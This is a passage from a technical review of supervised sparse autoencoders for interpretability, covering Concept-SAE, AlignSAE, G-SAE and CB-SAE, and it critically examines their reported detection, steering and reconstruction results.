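If concept scores reflect how confidently the network represents each concept, they should be less decisive when the network makes a mistake. Ding and colleagues treat each score as a probability and measure its entropy, which for a score s is:

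−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

The entropy is highest at s = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, a beard score of 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5.

They compared ordinary images, images that the network misclassified and adversarial images. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error.

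Entropy was consistently higher for misclassified images, but only slightly. At the last four ResNet-18 layers tested on ImageNet, it averaged roughly 0.17–0.19 for ordinary images and was 0.006–0.007 (3–4%) higher for misclassified ones. This difference supports a link between uncertain concepts and mistakes on average, but it probably wouldn't be much use for judging a single image.

Adversarial images gave less consistent results. At the same four ResNet layers, their entropy was between 0.001 and 0.015 higher than that of ordinary images, but in two early layers of the ViT on ImageNet it was lower. The first version of the paper explains both results by proposing that an attack can make some layers overconfident about a few concepts and others confused about many. Both effects are plausible, but if a rise and a fall both count as signs of an attack, the theory doesn't predict which way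 entropy will move at a layer that hasn't been measured.

Ding and colleagues nevertheless report detecting adversarial images well, with an AUC between 0.869 and 0.974. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The lowest of these results, an AUC of 0.869, was at layer 9 of the ResNet on ImageNet, where average entropy rose by only 0.001. If entropy followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUC would require averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation would then be about 0.0006, or a third of one percent of the average entropy. Real images almost certainly vary more than that, so the detector is probably responding to something other than a general rise in uncertainty, such as an unusual combination of concepts.

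That could still make a useful detector, but the fast gradient sign method is an old and simple attack, and a classifier trained directly on the activations might detect it just as well. An attacker who knew about the detector could also look for changes to the image that fool the network without changing the concept scores.

### Choosing which layer to retrain

The last experiment uses concept scores to find the layers most vulnerable to attack. For each layer, Ding and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the concept scores for ordinary images and those for adversarial ones. They then retrained one layer at a time for two epochs on a mixture of both kinds of image, keeping the others fixed. If the distance identifies weak layers, retraining the layers with the largest distances should help most.

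This table gives the network's accuracy on adversarial images. The last column is the rank correlation, calculated from their published figures, between a layer's distance before retraining and the accuracy after retraining that layer:

| Network and dataset | No retraining | Best single layer | All layers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CelebA | 70.1% | 87.7% | 93.3% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 39.8% | 68.1% | 80.5% | 0.94 |
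| ViT, ImageNet | 11.8% | 29.8% | 35.0% | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9.5% | 17.3% | 34.7% | 0.83 |

The prediction held up well. In both ResNets, the layer with the largest distance was the best one to retrain. In both ViTs, choosing the layer with the largest distance would have given an accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of the best. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the distances come from the original network and the accuracies from a separate intervention. Each comparison covers only six or seven layers, but the pattern appears in all four networks.

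It is less clear that the concepts are responsible. The later layers of ResNet-18 have many times more weights than the earlier ones, which gives the network more freedom to adapt when they are retrained. On CelebA, the distances also rose steadily with depth, so layer size could explain much of the correlation there. Layer size can't explain the ViT results, because a ViT's layers are all the same size. But a simpler measure, such as how far the attack moves the raw activation at each layer, might rank the layers equally well without any concepts.

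The concept scores often didn't become more stable as accuracy improved, although one would also expect that if distorted concepts were the main cause of the errors. Retraining the last ResNet layer on CelebA raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, more than any other single layer, but the distance at that layer fell only from 0.109 to 0.106. In the last layer of the ViT on the same dataset, the distance fell by almost half, from 0.119 to 0.062, although retraining that layer raised accuracy by only 4 points. The distance seems useful for choosing which layer to retrain, but retraining doesn't seem to improve accuracy by reducing it.

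Retraining all the layers worked better than retraining any one of them. On ImageNet, it gave the ResNet twice the accuracy of retraining the best single layer. Someone who can retrain the whole network therefore doesn't need to know which layer is weakest.

### The cost in reconstruction

Concept-SAE is meant to add labelled concepts while keeping what an ordinary SAE can do. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how much the concept tokens reduce reconstruction fidelity. Ding and colleagues show pictures of ResNet activations reconstructed with and without the free tokens, but neither version of the paper compares Concept-SAE's reconstruction numerically with that of a standard SAE, so they have not measured the trade-off.

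Measuring it would require an ordinary SAE trained on the same activations, with a code of similar size. One could then compare explained variance for the ordinary SAE, the concept tokens alone, and the concept and free tokens together, and check how much accuracy the classifier loses with each reconstruction. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2026) also anchors some concepts and leaves the rest of the code free. It does report the reconstruction error after removing a concept completely, and finds that this error approaches a theoretical bound.

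A good total reconstruction score would not validate the concept tokens, however. If the labels and masks were shuffled among the images before training, the tokenizer could not predict them, so it would do best by giving each concept the same score and map on every image. The concept tokens would then reconstruct little more than the average activation, leaving the rest to the free tokens. With enough free tokens, the total reconstruction could still be excellent. The concept tokens' contribution therefore has to be measured separately, for example by comparing them with a version trained on shuffled labels.

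### Noisy labels and concepts without a location

Ding and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. The first is that errors in the generated labels or masks can make the tokens misidentify concepts and impose a mistaken interpretation on the network. They expect this problem to shrink as the labelling models improve.

Some earlier vision-language models made substantial labelling errors. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three of them with human labels. On CelebA, the best model, LLaVA, had an average precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. Results varied greatly between datasets. Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in images, reached 0.97 and 0.90 on the CUB birds but only 0.56 and 0.54 on CelebA. In CBMs trained on such labels, "goatee" was among the concepts most entangled with others, which suggests that beard concepts may be especially affected.

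Newer models should do better, and Ding and colleagues may have used a better one. They could check its labels against CelebA's human labels, which cover 40 attributes, including goatees and the absence of a beard. Even with accurate labels, it would be unclear whether the token shows what the network itself represents or only what the token learned to detect from its labels.

The second limit is that masks suit concepts with a definite place in the image, such as a beard, but not age, lighting or artistic style. The instructions to GPT-4o already exclude many concepts that lack an outline by limiting it to attributes that a segmentation model can outline. They give "fur" as a good example and advise against "color" and "texture" as too broad and subjective. The experiments therefore test Concept-SAE only on the kind of concept that it suits best. One could train the other concepts on presence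 alone, without masks, but their tokens would lose the spatial supervision that distinguishes them from the single numbers in a CBM.

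## AlignSAE and guided autoencoders: binding concepts to slots in language models

Most concepts in text can't be outlined with a mask, so designs for language models tie latents to concepts with labels alone. In *AlignSAE*, posted in December 2025 and since published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this for relations between a person and a fact, such as "birth city" or "employer". They reserve one latent, or slot, for each relation and leave the rest free. G-SAE, a slightly earlier design, applies a simpler version of the idea to a larger model and has better measurements of how much the labels worsen reconstruction.

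### Two phases and four losses

Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about them. They then froze GPT-2 and trained an SAE on the model's activation at the last token of each question, just before the answer begins. The SAE had six slots and 100,000 free latents.

Concept-SAE trains its concept tokens first, but AlignSAE starts by learning to rebuild activations without labels. In the second phase all the latents keep learning, and training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

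- *Reconstruction and sparsity*: the usual SAE loss, which stops the SAE from discarding everything the labels leave out.
- *Binding*: a softmax turns the six slot values into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is high when the correct slot has a low probability. This stops a relation from settling in an arbitrary latent.
- *Decorrelation*: a penalty on correlations between slots and free latents, which discourages the free latents from carrying a second copy of the relation.
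- *Answer prediction*: a small extra network has to predict the first token of the answer from the value of the correct slot. This should prevent a slot from becoming a bare label with no bearing on the answer.

The binding loss makes the slots very similar to linear probes. The main addition is the decoder, which gives each slot a direction that helps rebuild the activation. The softmax also assumes that exactly one relation is present. That holds for every question in the data, so the binding tests show whether the correct slot is the most active, but not whether all six stay inactive on unrelated text.

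The decorrelation penalty would penalize the free tokens for dark and light beards described earlier, because both fire only on bearded faces and so correlate with the beard token. But it can miss less regular patterns. Suppose a free latent is either 0 or 2, equally often, on questions about birth dates, and 1 on all other questions. Its average is 1 on both kinds of question, so it has no correlation with the birth-date slot, even though its value identifies every birth-date question.

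The answer-prediction loss rewards a form of leakage, because a university slot whose strength varied slightly between universities would do better on it than a slot that only signalled "university". The slots seem to have learned little of this variation. In one published run the loss ended at 3.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token.

### One slot for each relation

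Each relation had four phrasings, two for training and two for testing. For example, the SAE was trained on "When was … born?" and tested on "What is …'s birth date?" At layer 6, roughly the middle of GPT-2, the correct slot had the highest value on all the training questions and on 91.2% of the questions with new phrasings. At layer 0, it had the highest value on only 23.2% of the training questions, where guessing would give 16.7%.

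To compare this with a standard SAE, Yang and colleagues calculated an effective number of latents for each relation. They averaged each latent's value over questions about the relation, converted the averages into shares of their total, and took the exponential of the shares' entropy. The result is 1 if only one latent is active and 2 if two are equally active. For the standard SAE, it was in the hundreds to thousands per relation at every layer, while for AlignSAE it was close to 1 from the middle layers onward.

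This comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. By the paper's definition, AlignSAE's count covers only the slots, so with six relations it can never exceed 6, and it omits any copies of a relation among the 100,000 free latents. The count also includes latents that respond equally to every relation. Five hundred latents that fire on every question would raise each relation's count by hundreds, although they carry no information about which relation the question concerns. The result shows that a user of AlignSAE knows where to look for a relation, but it is much weaker evidence that a standard SAE splits each relation across thousands of latents.

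### Swapping one question for another

The swap test checks whether a slot's direction affects GPT-2's answers. If h is the activation at the end of a question and v is the decoder direction of a different relation's slot, the edited activation is

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the edit. When the question was where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college, adding the "major" direction made GPT-2 answer "Dance", which is the major Yang and colleagues had given him. A swap counts as a success only if the answer is the correct fact about the same person. This is a demanding test, because the added direction is the same for everyone and GPT-2 has to supply the individual fact itself.

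At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 84.7% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Many of the failures were still answers of the right type, such as "Geography" for someone whose major was Physical Therapy. Yang and colleagues found that the share of failures with the right type rose from 75.3% at strength 2 to 83.0% at strength 10, and suggest that stronger edits more reliably produce the right type of answer. But there were five times as many failures at strength 10, so the share of all answers with the right type fell from about 96% to 87%.

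The paper's appendices give a higher success rate, 94.8%, for the same six-relation task, but no table contains it and Yang and colleagues don't state the strength that produced it. It may come from a later run or a different setting. The 84.7% figure is safer to cite because the paper states its layer and strength. The appendices also describe another version of the edit, which sets the original slot to zero and the new one to α, then replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction. In that version, reconstruction errors could also affect the answers.

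Yang and colleagues also checked whether steering damages the text GPT-2 writes from neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". A language model rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. Average coherence was 1.0 without steering and 1.1 with it, and fluency was 2.0 and 2.1. Steering could hardly have made coherence worse, since it was already at the bottom of the scale. These scores can't show that steering would be harmless in a model that writes well.

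### Two-step questions and a linear probe

A harder test used questions that combine two of 20 relations between people, such as "reports to" and "friend of". For "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", GPT-2 had to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The correct slot had the highest value at both steps every time.

Steering was far less successful than identifying the relation, which the slots did perfectly. The best swap rate was 7.86%, at a strength of about 50, compared with roughly 1.5–2.7% for a standard SAE. Yang and colleagues think the rate is low because the edit changes one position in one layer, while the answer also depends on what GPT-2 retrieves from earlier tokens. They conclude that binding a concept to a slot does not give full control over the model's reasoning.

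A linear probe on the same task identified the relation with nearly 100% accuracy. To steer with it, Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's weights for the original relation from the activation and added the weights for the new one, but AlignSAE achieved a higher swap rate. A plausible reason is that a probe's weights only have to distinguish relations, while a slot's decoder direction also has to resemble what the relation adds to the activation.

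This supports using slots for steering, but not for detection, where the probe did just as well. A comparison of the two methods on the six-relation task, where swaps usually work, would have been more informative. Another useful baseline would have been the average activation for the new relation minus the average for the original one, which needs labels but no SAE.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version with 91 slots on relations from FB15K, a dataset of facts about films, places, sports and other subjects. The correct slot was the most active on 98.7% of training questions and on 75.7% of test questions with new phrasings or people, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The design can therefore handle many more concepts, though less accurately on new questions. They report no swaps for the 91 relations, so it is unclear whether these slots can steer the model.

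### Removing one part at a time

The ablations show which losses matter for the six-relation task. For each version, the table gives the share of newly phrased questions on which the correct slot won, along with the best swap rate at any strength tested:

| Version | Correct slot, new phrasings | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| No binding | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
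| No decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| No answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

Without decorrelation, the slots still identified the relation more than two-thirds of the time, but swaps almost always failed, so accurate identification is poor evidence that a slot can steer the model. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to leakage, and the SAE's structure suggests how that could happen. Suppose that birth-date questions add some direction u to the activation. If free latents already write u into the reconstruction, the slot's own direction can point almost anywhere, or be close to zero, without increasing the error. The slot will still fire on birth-date questions, because its encoder weights determine when it fires, but adding its direction to another question's activation will not make the model treat that question as one about a birth date.

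The version without answer prediction is harder to explain, because its slots identified the relation no better than chance even though it kept the binding loss, which trains them to do so. The slots may have become stuck at zero, where ReLU passes no gradient, so training could not reactivate them. Swaps still succeeded 72% of the time, but only at 50 times the strength the full version needed. The encoder and decoder were therefore mismatched in the opposite way, with slots that could steer the model but not detect the relation. The results don't include variation across training runs, so this could also be one unlucky run.

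Another ablation skipped the unsupervised phase and used all the losses from the start. Reconstruction error rose from 0.0256 to 0.0412, and the average value of the free latents was about 13 times higher, so the code was much less sparse. The free latents also became highly redundant, as a measure of how much they vary together rose from 4.8 to 157.8. Binding barely changed, at 97.0% without the unsupervised phase and 95.4% with it.

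The paper says at one point that training did not penalise this redundancy, but the published total losses add up only if it did, with a weight of 0.01. This penalty accounts for essentially all of the reported increase in total loss, from 1.86 to 3.34. The first phase evidently matters much more for the quality of the free latents than for the labels, and a user who checked only the slots would not notice that this phase was missing.

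### Reconstruction errors at different layers

AlignSAE's squared error was 0.0000653 at layer 0 and 0.0742 at layer 6, more than 1,000 times as high. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to giving the code an interpretable structure. But the errors are not normalized, and squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which usually grows as successive layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Every question also ends with a question mark, so the activations at that token probably differ very little at layer 0. That would make them easy to reconstruct and would also explain why the slots could not separate the relations there.

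Explained variance would allow a fairer comparison between layers, but it wouldn't show how much supervision worsens reconstruction, because the SAEs at both layers were trained with the same labels. Yang and colleagues trained a standard SAE for their other comparisons but don't report its reconstruction error, even in the appendices, so this trade-off remains unmeasured, as with Concept-SAE.

### How labels guide G-SAE

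*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does measure this trade-off. Their guided sparse autoencoder, G-SAE, uses activations from Llama-3-8B, a language model with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2. They trained separate versions to recognise toxic text, Shakespearean style, and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

G-SAE reserves the first few latents for the labelled concepts. A sigmoid function keeps the value fᵢ of each one between 0 and 1, so it can represent how strongly the concept is present. If yᵢ is the label, the loss for that latent is

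−yᵢ log fᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ)

The training objective is the reconstruction error plus the average of this loss over the labelled latents, with equal weight by default. When only whole passages have labels, every token in a passage receives the passage's label. Unlike AlignSAE's softmax, this loss treats each concept separately, so several can be present at once, or none. Training uses no decorrelation penalty. The SAE has 24,576 latents and keeps the 2,048 largest for each token, far more than the 40 to 160 that many other SAEs for language models keep.

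Apart from the step that selects the largest latents, each labelled latent is a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe. G-SAE should therefore detect its concepts about as well as a probe trained on the same labels, and much better than a latent trained without them. Härle and colleagues compare G-SAE's detection only with other SAEs, so their results don't show whether it detects concepts better than a simple probe.

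### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle and colleagues designed a score to measure how well one latent captures a concept and how much of the concept lies elsewhere. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses decision trees, which classify each input by asking whether one latent after another exceeds a threshold. It has three parts:

- *Capacity* is the accuracy of the best single latent.
- The *local score* is twice the drop in accuracy when that latent is removed and the next best one takes its place.
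- The *global score* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more latents to the best one.

The FMS is the capacity multiplied by the average of the other two. For usernames, G-SAE's best latent had an accuracy of 0.93, a local score of 0.53 and a global score of 0.94:

FMS = 0.93 × (0.53 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.68

The standard SAE's FMS was 0.69 × (0.04 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.26. A perfect latent would score 1. If no latent contained any information about the concept, the capacity on balanced data would be 0.5, the local score 0 and the global score 1, since adding latents would not help, so the FMS would still be 0.25. The FMS therefore barely distinguishes a concept spread over many latents from one that is absent.

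These are the main results. The fourth column, calculated from the published local scores, gives the accuracy of G-SAE's best remaining latent after the labelled one is removed:

| Concept | Best latent, standard SAE | Labelled latent, G-SAE | Next best latent, G-SAE | FMS, standard SAE | FMS, G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
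| Private information | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Each of the 26 concepts had its labelled latent as its best detector. The standard SAE needed 41 latents on average to match that latent's accuracy, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as usernames and phone numbers. But G-SAE's next best latent was about as accurate as the standard SAE's best one. The labels gave each concept a good detector but left information about the concept in other latents, as one would expect without a decorrelation penalty.

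That isn't always a fault. One of the other latents that detected toxicity fired on swear words, and one that detected Shakespearean style fired on words like "shall". Both could be valid latents with their own labels, yet they lower the SAE's FMS. Härle and colleagues suggest dividing toxicity into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity.

### Steering with G-SAE

Härle and colleagues steered Llama with the decoder directions of the labelled latents. Their success score averages two ratings, one for the intended change and one for the quality of the writing. They compared G-SAE with several methods, including DiffVec, which calculates a steering vector from the activations of labelled examples without training an SAE:

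| Goal | No steering | DiffVec | Standard SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Less private information | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

G-SAE scored highest or tied for highest on every goal, with a clear lead on style and privacy. On the other two goals, DiffVec did about as well with only 45 to 120 labelled examples, while G-SAE trained on the full datasets. Someone who wants to change one known behaviour may not need an SAE. G-SAE's advantage is that the latent used for steering can also measure how strongly the concept is present, so the user can adjust the strength of each edit when steering several concepts together.

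### What the labels cost in fidelity

Härle and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that supervision does not reduce fidelity or general usefulness. When they trained both kinds of SAE from scratch, G-SAE's squared error was twice the standard SAE's for private information (0.264 against 0.131), about a quarter higher for toxicity, and the same for Shakespearean style. G-SAE preserved Llama's predictions better on two of the three datasets and about equally well on the third. However, all of these SAEs were trained on small, specialised datasets and damaged the predictions heavily, recovering 57% to 81% of the loss.

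A better test started with an existing SAE for Llama-3-8B, trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, and fine-tuned it with labels:

| Labels | Loss recovered, before | Loss recovered, after | FMS, before | FMS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | 99.1% | 97.7% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Toxicity | 99.1% | 97.6% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 24 kinds of private information | 99.1% | 89.7% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

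For a single concept, the share of the loss the SAE failed to recover rose from 0.9% to about 2.4%. For 24 concepts it rose to 10.3%, and squared error quadrupled from 0.002 to 0.008. Stopping after 25 passes through the data instead of 100 kept most of the gain in FMS, at 0.31, and recovered 95.0% of the loss. Härle and colleagues also mention that in earlier experiments, giving the labels more weight made the latents more interpretable but slightly worsened reconstruction.

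This is the clearest evidence so far that labels can reduce fidelity, but they may not explain the whole drop. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could make an SAE worse at rebuilding general text even without labels, and the experiment didn't include a control fine-tuned without them. The main text attributes the "before" figures to G-SAE applied during pretraining, while the appendix lists the same numbers for the original, unsupervised SAE. The comparison is therefore between an SAE with labels and one without, so it can't show whether labels work better early or late in training.

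Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of anchor in *VASAE*. They encourage latents to line up with the vectors that represent tokens in the language model's vocabulary, then name each latent after the nearest token. They report no loss of reconstruction quality compared with a standard SAE. The method needs no labelled examples, but its names are limited to pieces of text, so a relation like "birth city" would have no obvious anchor. Each name also comes from the latent's direction and not from the inputs that activate it, so a latent close to the vector for "Paris" might also fire on passages that aren't about Paris.

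## CB-SAE and supervised dictionaries: replacing features or fixing them in advance

AlignSAE and G-SAE add labelled latents to an SAE and keep all the others. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) propose CB-SAE, a design for image models, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026). CB-SAE deletes more than half of a trained SAE's latents, then adds concept tokens for missing concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues justify deleting so many latents with a survey of how useful each one was.

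### A survey of 65,536 latents

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, then gave each of its 65,536 latents two scores.

The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which needs a list of candidate concepts. For each concept, a CLIP model rates how well the name fits each image in a large set. CLIP-Dissect then compares these ratings with the latent's values on the same images. The concept whose ratings are most similar to those values becomes the latent's label, and the degree of similarity is the latent's score.

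To measure steerability, they adapted Pach and colleagues' test, which raises one latent at a time while LLaVA describes a white image in one word. The score measures how similar in meaning LLaVA's word is to the latent's label. Raising a latent labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", but raising one labelled "file cabinet" made it answer "fax".

They then divided the latents into four groups, according to whether each score was above or below average. The last column gives the average change in squared error, in millionths, when they set a single latent to zero:

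| Interpretability | Steerability | Share of latents | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Above average | 18.8% | 3.9 |
| Above average | Below average | 19.9% | 1.4 |
| Below average | Above average | 25.0% | 11 |
| Below average | Below average | 36.3% | 16 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude from the 18.8% that the vast majority of latents are not directly useful. But many latents will always fall below an average, however good the SAE is. When the researchers instead used the average steerability of CLIP's own neurons as the threshold, the share of latents that scored well on both measures rose to 29.1%.

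The two scores in the table show little relation to each other. About 38.7% of latents were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability, so if the scores were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average in both. The actual figure is barely higher. In an SAE for UnCLIP, an image generator, 11.9% were above average in both, below the 14.4% expected by chance. One would expect a closer link, because a wrong label should lower both scores. Wang and colleagues had found only a weak relation between interpretability and steering across whole SAEs, and this survey finds the same for individual latents.

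The last column shows that deleting a latent with low interpretability changed the reconstruction error more than deleting one with high interpretability, by a factor of about 3 among the steerable latents and 11 among the rest. Deleting a latent that scored low on both interpretability and steerability changed the error most, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe these latents as largely inactive. These are averages, so a few very active latents in each group could account for much of the difference.

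#### Concepts with no latent

The survey also counted how many concepts on a list CLIP-Dissect assigned to at least one latent:

| Concept list | Concepts | Share with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
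| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28.0% |

These figures depend on the list as well as the SAE. Each latent gets only one label, so a latent for sofas can count towards "sofa" or "couch" but not both, and longer lists contain more near-synonyms. Many common English words also name things a photograph can't show. But every latent gets a label however poor the match, so the 96.3% probably includes some concepts that the SAE doesn't represent. Even so, someone who needs a particular concept can't count on finding it in the SAE. More than a quarter of the concepts on the VLG-CBM list were not assigned to any latent, although the SAE had over 13 times as many latents as the list has concepts and was trained on ImageNet images.

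### Pruning, then filling the gaps

CB-SAE starts from the trained SAE and changes it in three steps:

1. Add each latent's two scores together, keep the 30,000 latents with the highest totals and delete the other 35,536. The weights of the retained latents stay frozen.
2. Take the user's list of concepts and cross off those that a retained latent already has as its label.
3. Add one concept token for each concept that remains.

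In the main version, the concept list came from VLG-CBM and the last step added about 2,170 concept tokens. The retained latents must therefore have covered about 2,560 of the 4,729 concepts, whereas the full SAE covered 3,445. Pruning seems to have deleted the only latents for nearly 900 concepts, so the last step had to add concept tokens for them.

If z is the code of the retained latents and c the values of the concept tokens, the reconstruction is

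x̂ = b + Dz + D′ top₅(c)

where D and D′ hold the directions of the two groups and top₅ keeps only the five largest values. Training takes turns between three objectives:

- *Reconstruction* reduces the squared error. It updates both the encoder and the decoder of the concept tokens.
- *Interpretability* uses a small CLIP model to rate how well each concept's name fits each image. The encoder learns to give each token values that follow these ratings. The loss cubes both sets of numbers before comparing them, so the strongest values count most.
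- *Steerability* passes the rebuilt activation back through the concept tokens' encoder. The decoder learns to make the resulting values match CLIP's ratings too.

Nobody has to label images, so a user can add a concept just by naming it. In Concept-SAE, Ding and colleagues also took labels from a vision-language model, but they needed masks as well.

The steerability objective checks only whether the SAE's own encoder can detect the concept in the rebuilt activation, and doesn't involve LLaVA or UnCLIP. Adding it improved steering by 2.9%.

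CB-SAE has no equivalent of AlignSAE's decorrelation penalty. It avoids duplicates by leaving out concepts that already have a latent. But a concept without its own latent may still be spread over several retained latents, and nothing in training discourages a concept token from overlapping with them.

### Where the gains come from

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the ordinary SAE. These averages combine two measures of each kind on three models. One steering test turns off every latent except the chosen one, and the other leaves the rest at their values for a white image:

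| Model steered | CLIP-Dissect score | Monosemanticity | Steering, others off | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

The steering average contains an arithmetic error. The two gains for LLaVA-MORE, 7.3% and 6.8%, average about 7%, but the paper gives 14.0%, which is roughly their sum. Correcting this lowers the overall average from 14.5% to about 12.2%. Most of the corrected average comes from LLaVA-1.5, where steering improved by 27.5%, compared with only 2.1% for UnCLIP.

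The interpretability average combines gains of about 56% in CLIP-Dissect scores and about 9% in monosemanticity. CLIP-Dissect scores were part of the criterion for keeping latents, but monosemanticity was not, so the 9% gain is better evidence of a general improvement.

For LLaVA-1.5, Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each group of latents separately:

| Latents | Number | CLIP-Dissect score | Steering, others off | Steering, white image |
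|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAE | 65,536 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted latents | 35,536 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained latents | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Concept tokens | about 2,170 | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE | about 32,170 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Pruning alone raises the CLIP-Dissect score from 0.154 to 0.238, which is 93% of the total gain. It also accounts for all of the steering gain, since adding the concept tokens slightly lowers the average steering score. Pruning doesn't change the weights of the retained latents. Their average is higher because the low-scoring ones were removed. Anyone with an ordinary SAE could get the same benefit by ranking its latents and ignoring the bottom half.

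Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the CLIP-Dissect evaluation with seven different models, and CB-SAE scored 51–58% higher than the ordinary SAE with each one, so the selection doesn't just reflect a quirk of one CLIP model. This suggests that the retained latents match their labels better than the deleted ones, but pruning doesn't improve the retained latents themselves.

The concept tokens, the new part of CB-SAE, have the highest interpretability score. This is partly by construction, because CLIP-Dissect compares a latent's values with CLIP's ratings, which are close to what the tokens learned to reproduce. The tokens steer better than the average latent in the full SAE but less well than the retained latents, which were selected for steerability. The tokens also had to represent concepts that the retained latents lacked, which may be harder. It would be more useful to compare each token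 with the best latent for the same concept in the original SAE, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

Another version has no ordinary latents and gives every concept on the list its own token. It scored 0.308 for interpretability and 0.238 and 0.232 for steering, beating the full SAE on all three measures. A user with a complete list of concepts may therefore not need the SAE. But keeping 30,000 of the SAE's latents improves average steering and allows for concepts missing from the list.

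Steering scores may not carry over from one model to another. Across the 1,329 concepts with tokens in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the correlation between the two steering scores was only 0.06. The versions used different CLIP models and layers, so their tokens also differed.

Pruning can even change when the retained latents fire. Kulkarni and colleagues also built a CB-SAE from a TopK SAE in which 52,965 of the 65,536 latents never fired. Only 12,571 were live, so the 30,000 they kept must have included at least 17,429 dead ones, yet they report no dead latents after pruning. They attribute this to the removal of latents that fired often. This is possible under a TopK rule, because removing a latent that was among the top K lets another fire instead. But a score calculated before pruning is then a poor guide to a latent that started firing only afterwards.

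### What pruning does to fidelity

Although squared error is one of CB-SAE's training objectives, neither the paper nor its appendix reports it for the finished design, and neither gives explained variance. The appendix instead measures how accurately CLIP classifies ImageNet photographs from the reconstructions, without any training on the ImageNet categories:

| Scores used for pruning | ImageNet accuracy |
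|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 74.07% |
| Both scores | 73.78% |
| Interpretability only | 73.39% |
| Steerability only | 70.99% |

CB-SAE loses 0.29 percentage points, a good result for a code with half as many latents. But the test is lenient, because an SAE could discard the background, the lighting and an object's position without affecting the object's category.

ImageNet accuracy and squared error also depend most on different latents. When Kulkarni and colleagues deleted latents one at a time, those with low interpretability had the most effect on squared error. Yet accuracy fell much further when they pruned by steerability than when they pruned by interpretability. This is probably because interpretable latents tend to represent recognisable objects, which ImageNet accuracy depends on, while squared error counts everything in the activation. CB-SAE could therefore have a noticeably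 higher squared error than the ordinary SAE and still classify photographs almost as well.

The appendix also has no result for the pruned SAE without the concept tokens, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy they restored. Letting more concept tokens be active at once improved accuracy, but letting more than about 30 be active made steering with them worse. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the chosen concept then competes with too many others in the reconstruction.

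### Labelling latents that already exist

Two designs for image generators keep the whole SAE and attach concepts to latents it has already learned. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) is a method for stopping Stable Diffusion from drawing particular things. For each of 20 objects and 50 styles, it finds the latent whose activity increases most when the concept is present, then fine-tunes the SAE with labels taken from the prompts so that this latent represents the concept more strongly. On a benchmark that rewards removing an object while keeping everything else, it scored an average of 91.5%, compared with 82.3% for a similar method without labels.

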